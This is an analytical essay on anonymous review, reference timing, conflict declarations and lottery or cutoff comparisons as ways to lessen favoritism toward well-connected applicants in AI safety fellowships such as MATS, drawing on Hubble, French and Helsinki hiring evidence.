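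### Hiding names at first review

If selectors don't know who an applicant or her referees are, they have to judge the work first. The best-documented example of hiding names is the review of proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope. Scientists submit more than 1,000 proposals a year, and reviewers often know the applicants. Between 2001 and 2012, 23.5% of proposals led by men succeeded, compared with 18.6% of those led by women. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates observing time, then hid names in steps. It took the lead investigator's name off the front page, later cut first names to initials, and then listed teams alphabetically. In 2018 it removed names altogether and told applicants to write so that reviewers couldn't identify them.

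Strolger and Natarajan (2019), in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*, describe the first fully anonymous round, which they helped to run. A staff member called a leveler sat with each panel and stopped any discussion that moved from the science to the people proposing it. After ranking the proposals, a panel could look at the names and disqualify a team that seemed unable to do the work, but most panels declined.

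Proposals led by women succeeded slightly more often than those led by men in that round (8.7% and 8.0%), for the first time in 18 years of records. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, count 138 proposals led by women and 351 led by men, so about 12 and 28 succeeded. With one fewer success, the women's rate would have been no higher than the men's.

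Johnson and Kirk studied 15,545 applications over 16 rounds and found that the gap between men and women fell from 5 percentage points to about 2. But only the last of their five "after" rounds was fully anonymous. Neill Reid, who first measured the gap for the institute, says that partial steps such as removing the leader's name from the team list changed nothing (Berkowitz, 2021, *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*). In *Dual Anonymous Proposal Review*, Donahue reports that in later rounds the gap had narrowed but not closed, and that women with doctorates from before 2000 did no better than under the old system.

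Newcomers are a closer match for fellowship applicants without ties, and their gains were much larger. Berkowitz reports that scientists who had never led a winning proposal before led about 5% of the winning ones in the decade before full anonymity and 30% in the three rounds after it. Donahue offers a less flattering explanation. Teams used to gain by naming their most famous member as leader, but had no reason to once names were hidden. The same team could then win with a junior member in charge. Nobody had compared the career stages of proposal leaders before and after the change.

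NASA's figures for one solar physics program suggest that more early-career scientists applied under anonymous review and that they did better. According to *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), they led 34.4% of submissions and 35.5% of awards in 2019, under ordinary review, and 40.3% of submissions and 46.7% of awards in 2020, under anonymous review. Their success rate rose from 1.05 to 1.3 times that of other applicants, though this compares only two years. Results elsewhere are less clear. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) reports that at ALMA, a group of radio telescopes in Chile, changes in men's and women's acceptance rates were too small to attribute to anonymity.

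Anonymous review takes extra work. The team behind the Chandra X-ray telescope needed an extra person in the room to keep discussions on topic. It also suits fellowship applications less well than telescope proposals, because an application is about a person rather than a project. A résumé without publications, employers or past supervisors has little left in it. Work tests and answers about a research idea are easier to anonymize. Reviewers in a small specialty may still guess who wrote them, but NASA's reviewers said they felt freer to concentrate on the science even when they could guess. Thorsten Markus, who manages a NASA program on ice research, had seen established scientists "get away with things that early-career scientists would not", such as leaving out scientific detail, because reviewers knew them. A mentor reading a former intern's vague proposal could easily make the same allowance.

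### When hiding names removes useful context

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment in France in which anonymous résumés had the opposite effect from the one their supporters wanted. The researchers worked with the public employment service, which randomly sent participating firms either ordinary résumés or anonymous ones that left out the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age and family situation. The study defined minority candidates as immigrants, children of immigrants and people living in deprived neighborhoods.

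J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that the interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other candidates when firms saw ordinary résumés, and 13 points lower when the résumés were anonymous. The gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points.

Part of the explanation is that participation was voluntary. About 62% of invited firms joined, and they had been friendlier to minority candidates than the firms that declined. The other part is that minority candidates more often had gaps in their work history, which these firms seem to have overlooked when they knew who the candidate was. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that the government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of the experiment, but adds that a compulsory scheme might have worked quite differently.

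Helsinki's city government came closer to a compulsory scheme by making hiring anonymous for some job titles. Kanninen and Kiviholma, in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, found that the city hired more people with foreign names. Anonymity had no effect on wages or on how long people stayed, so the new hires apparently suited their jobs no worse. They also found that letting managers opt in changed which managers used anonymous hiring, and this may explain the French result. If a fellowship let mentors choose blind review, the mentors who chose it would probably be those who need it least.

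The French result also suggests hiding only some of an applicant's information. An applicant who taught herself machine learning in a country with no AI laboratory may have a thin record for her age, and reviewers can't see why if the form hides where she lives. A program could hide her name and her referees' employers but leave her circumstances visible. Mentors would still learn her name at the interview, and IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* points out that discrimination may occur at that stage instead.

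### Reading references late

Programs can also collect references but leave them unread until selectors have judged the applicant's own work. Waiting until then to contact referees also saves effort. MATS's summer 2026 applicants had 3,172 referees on record, but contacting only those of the 804 people who reached mentors would have meant at most 1,608 requests. MATS now does something similar, contacting referees only for selected candidates.

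Asking for references late in the process helps applicants who have nobody impressive to name, as long as the earlier stages give them a way to stand out. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes an applicant who got into an OpenAI stream for autumn 2026 with no AI safety experience. The applicant thought an essay on a research idea was the main reason for the interview, but suspected that having published a mathematics paper with a well-known figure in that field also helped. Selectors can see a famous name on a résumé long before they read any reference letter.

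How much a program loses by reading references late depends on what those references can change. At Hubble, the late review of the team could only remove a proposal, and it rarely, if ever, did so. A fellowship that copied this rule would catch the occasional applicant who is dishonest or impossible to work with. But a former supervisor's recommendation could not help a good researcher who looks poor on paper, so the fellowship would lose much of the information that makes ties useful.

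It would be better for mentors to write down a provisional ranking before opening the references, then give a reason for any change. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record of how much the references mattered. It would also help reconcile two parts of the advice from MATS, which favors highlighting safety referees to mentors but warns against giving the label much weight as a predictor of performance. Mentors who see the label only after a first ranking can still use it, but it can't affect how they read the rest of the application.

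### Standard forms and declared conflicts

Standard questions help most when the reader doesn't know the referee, and the most useful one is probably about the comparison group. Anyone can interpret an answer like "among the best three of the 40 students I have supervised in six years." Referees can still exaggerate, and the form takes them some time to fill in. Those who have supervised only two people can't say much on it.

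The evidence for such forms is indirect. Rankings against peers were among the few features of medical school letters that predicted anything, but no AI safety program seems to have tested a form against free text. People using the same form may also still mean different things by their ratings. One manager from industry described a technical hiring round that failed because the panelists had different ideas of a strong candidate, which didn't show in their final scores. Before the next round they wrote out the criteria and agreed how much each one mattered, and found the discussion more useful than the scores. A program that runs twice a year could also keep each referee's ratings and check them against how the fellows turned out. This would let a referee the program didn't know, such as a professor in Nairobi, build a track record by describing three fellows accurately.

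Conflict-of-interest rules deal with favor more directly, but they hardly work when selectors decide for themselves whether to withdraw. In Spain, almost no professors withdrew from judging their own doctoral students. The NIH's stricter rule would be awkward for a fellowship, because the mentor who knows an applicant is often the one who would supervise her. It makes little sense to bar supervisors from choosing whom they supervise.

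A mentor could instead declare the tie and put what she knows on the same form that other referees use. A second mentor would then score the applicant's work without seeing that form. Streams with a single mentor would have to borrow a second one, which takes time that senior researchers don't have. But the declaration alone would take almost no time, and it would record which applicants each mentor already knew, data that MATS's analyses lack.

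### Open calls and invitations

An open call lets strangers apply, but organizers then have to read the applications. Private invitations avoid this work, though they usually go to the organizers' own contacts.

Invitation-only programs don't have to favor people the organizers know, if organizers choose a criterion first and then look for people who meet it. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes Praxis, an event that introduced champion debaters to AI safety. It had no application process, and the organizers researched whom to invite. Debating results are public, and most champion debaters have no connection to the field, so this closed list may have brought in more outsiders than an open call on an AI safety forum would have.

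An open call can also favor insiders, because they know what the later stages involve. The applicant who joined the OpenAI stream spent 35 to 40 hours applying, including 20 to 25 on essays for nine streams, with about a week to write them. The applicant later thought 24 hours in total would have been enough and recommended applying to three to five streams. Someone with a friend in the previous cohort could have heard this advice before applying.

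Another MATS fellow, who was first rejected by several programs, asked programs to publish their deadlines and expected workload at the start. The fellow argued that unclear timelines favor applicants with a lot of spare time over the best ones. The fellow also wanted programs to publish the backgrounds of people they had accepted, so that promising applicants wouldn't rule themselves out. A program could post all of this on a web page in an afternoon.

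### Letters from one program to another

The same fellow was tired of rejections that praised a "profile" without explaining anything, and proposed that programs write recommendations for strong applicants they couldn't take. Each letter would describe the applicant's specific strengths and weaknesses, give the reason for the rejection, include the applicant's answers, and suggest that other programs move the applicant forward quickly.

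Such a letter would help an outsider in a way that ordinary references don't, because it comes from people whose standards other programs know and she can earn it without having worked at a safety organization. Other programs would also save time, since they now review many of the same people from scratch. MATS could start with the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. At an hour per letter, one employee could write all of them in less than two weeks.

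A program has little reason to start writing these letters alone, because most of the benefit goes to others. The fellow thought that only the largest programs could make the letters normal. A more serious problem is that letters pass on a program's mistakes as well as its knowledge. If MATS's mentors undervalue a certain kind of applicant, those applicants get neither a place nor a letter, while someone the mentors favor but narrowly reject gets a head start at four other programs. Letters would therefore work best as one more reference, read late in the selection process, rather than as a pass to the final round.

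Kairos is working on Talent Commons, a database through which programs such as MATS and Horizon could share leads about people who have consented. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of Talent Operations* includes turning informal referrals into a structured process, "so good matches don't depend on whether someone thinks to ask Neav", a colleague at Kairos. That would make the existing network easier to enter. However, applicants should be able to see their own entries, since a careless remark in a shared database could affect their applications to every program in the field.

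### What central review changed at MATS

MATS already made one large change of this kind in summer 2026, when it replaced separate stream reviews with a central process that it calls "partially-blinded". MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the shares of men and women who passed, meaning they got an offer or a place on the waiting list, using an approximation for the two oldest cohorts. The ranges in the table are 95% margins of error.

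| Cohort | Who reviewed | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | Streams | 8.2% (5.9–11.4%) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8%) |
| 8.0 | Streams | 7.0% (5.2–9.4%) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0%) |
| 9.0 | Streams, with some central scoring | 9.3% (7.0–12.2%) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2%) |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | Central, then streams | 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8%) |

The summer 2026 ranges overlap, and there is no clear break from earlier cohorts. In the three earlier cohorts combined, 8.1% of men and 8.4% of women passed. Men went from 0.3 points behind to 1.3 points ahead in summer 2026, but the margin of error on that change is about 4 points either way. The summer 2026 figures cover only 1,373 of the 2,203 applicants and 107 of the 189 who passed, presumably because the others didn't give their gender.

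Even complete gender figures couldn't show whether community ties lost weight, because gender is not a measure of ties. Suppose a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women have a safety referee, and mentors rank 20% of the people with one and 7% of those without. Mentors would then rank 9.6% of each gender. If they stopped considering referees and ranked 9.6% of everyone, the gender figures would not change.

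The change also coincided with growth in the applicant pool, from 878 in cohort 7.0 to 2,210 in cohort 10.0, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. A bigger pool may contain more strangers or more weak applications. Central review may also have reduced the influence of ties on who reached a mentor while leaving mentors free to give ties as much weight as before.

MATS sorted referees by type for both 9.0 and 10.0, so it could make a more useful comparison by checking whether a safety referee raised an applicant's chances less in 10.0 than in 9.0. Two cohorts wouldn't be enough to settle the matter.

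Partial centralization also did not clearly lead to better fellows. Mentors' average rating rose from 7.16 out of 10 in the previous cohort to 7.52 in cohort 9.0, and MATS reports that the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% to 40%. But the average was 7.34 in the cohort before those two, which had no central scoring, so changes of this size may have nothing to do with the rules.

### Testing ties with people near the cutoff

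Programs that follow only the people they admit can't easily tell whether any of these rules picks better fellows. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 AI safety programs and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants. The specialist proposed comparing applicants just above the admissions cutoff with those just below it, a method called *regression discontinuity*. If scores are noisy, the two groups should be nearly alike except that one got in, so a sudden difference in how they do later is probably the program's effect. The main outcome would be whether someone works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, which public career profiles often show.

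Some evidence suggests scores are that noisy. One senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and rated them again later. The average barely moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average".

A commenter familiar with global health research wanted to go further and, for one round, admit people by lottery from among the best applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected. Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years, so every cohort matters, and slightly worse fellows could waste the time of the best mentors. Mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept someone else. The outcomes Kidd cares about most, such as new organizations and important research, also take 6 to 18 months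 to appear.

Supporters of the cutoff comparison pointed out that Kidd's objections are much weaker against it. It can use past applications, so no mentor has to accept anyone and no cohort gets worse. Past applicants may need to consent, however, because they gave their data for a different purpose. Most programs are also too small to learn much alone and would have to pool their results. Someone with experience at ML4Good also objected that a few exceptional participants may produce most of a program's value, and comparing borderline applicants reveals nothing about those participants.

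MATS would have to choose the right cutoff. The line between the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list is more promising than the composite score cutoff that decided who reached mentors in summer 2026, though each stream drew its offer line separately. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who passed the composite cutoff in the ordinary way. People just above that cutoff had almost the same chance of a place as people just below it, so comparing them would show nothing about the fellowship.

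To learn about ties, a program would split both groups by whether applicants had a safety referee. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Applicants near the cutoff | Just admitted: in the field later | Just rejected: in the field later | Added by a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety referee | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Without one | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

In this example, fellows with a safety referee do better afterwards, but a place makes three times as much difference to those without one. A program that looked only at its alumni would conclude that it should admit more insiders. But working in the field is a poor measure of ability when connections also help people get jobs. To find out whether mentors had favored insiders, someone who doesn't know the applicants would have to grade their research, including work that rejected applicants did elsewhere.

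A lottery among near-equals gives cleaner answers. If the program forms the pool without looking at references, and the winners with safety referees then do better research, the references contained something the scores missed. If the program counts references when forming the pool, winners with and without safety referees should do equally well. If those with safety referees do worse, the program gave their referees too much credit.

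The lottery could follow mentors' choices more closely than Kidd's reply suggests. Streams listed 189 people they were willing to take for 126 places, so MATS could guarantee each mentor's top choices and fill only the last place by lottery from the rest of that mentor's list. If the mentor can barely tell those people apart, choosing among them at random loses little. The bigger obstacle is the small sample. With 40 lottery winners, 15 of them with safety referees, MATS could reliably detect a difference in research quality between those with and without such referees only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is very large. Pooling six such lotteries would lower that threshold to just under 0.4.

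MATS could learn about favoritism sooner by hiding where referees work, for a random half of applicants, until mentors have submitted their rankings. Mentors would still choose everyone they supervise, and MATS would have a result within weeks. If mentors saw 250 applicants with safety referees, as many as applied in summer 2026, and hiding the employer cut the share they ranked from 20% to 10%, MATS would have about a 60% chance of detecting the drop in one round and almost a 90% chance over two. A drop would show that the employer's name was influencing mentors, but MATS would need later evidence on the fellows' research to tell whether it should.
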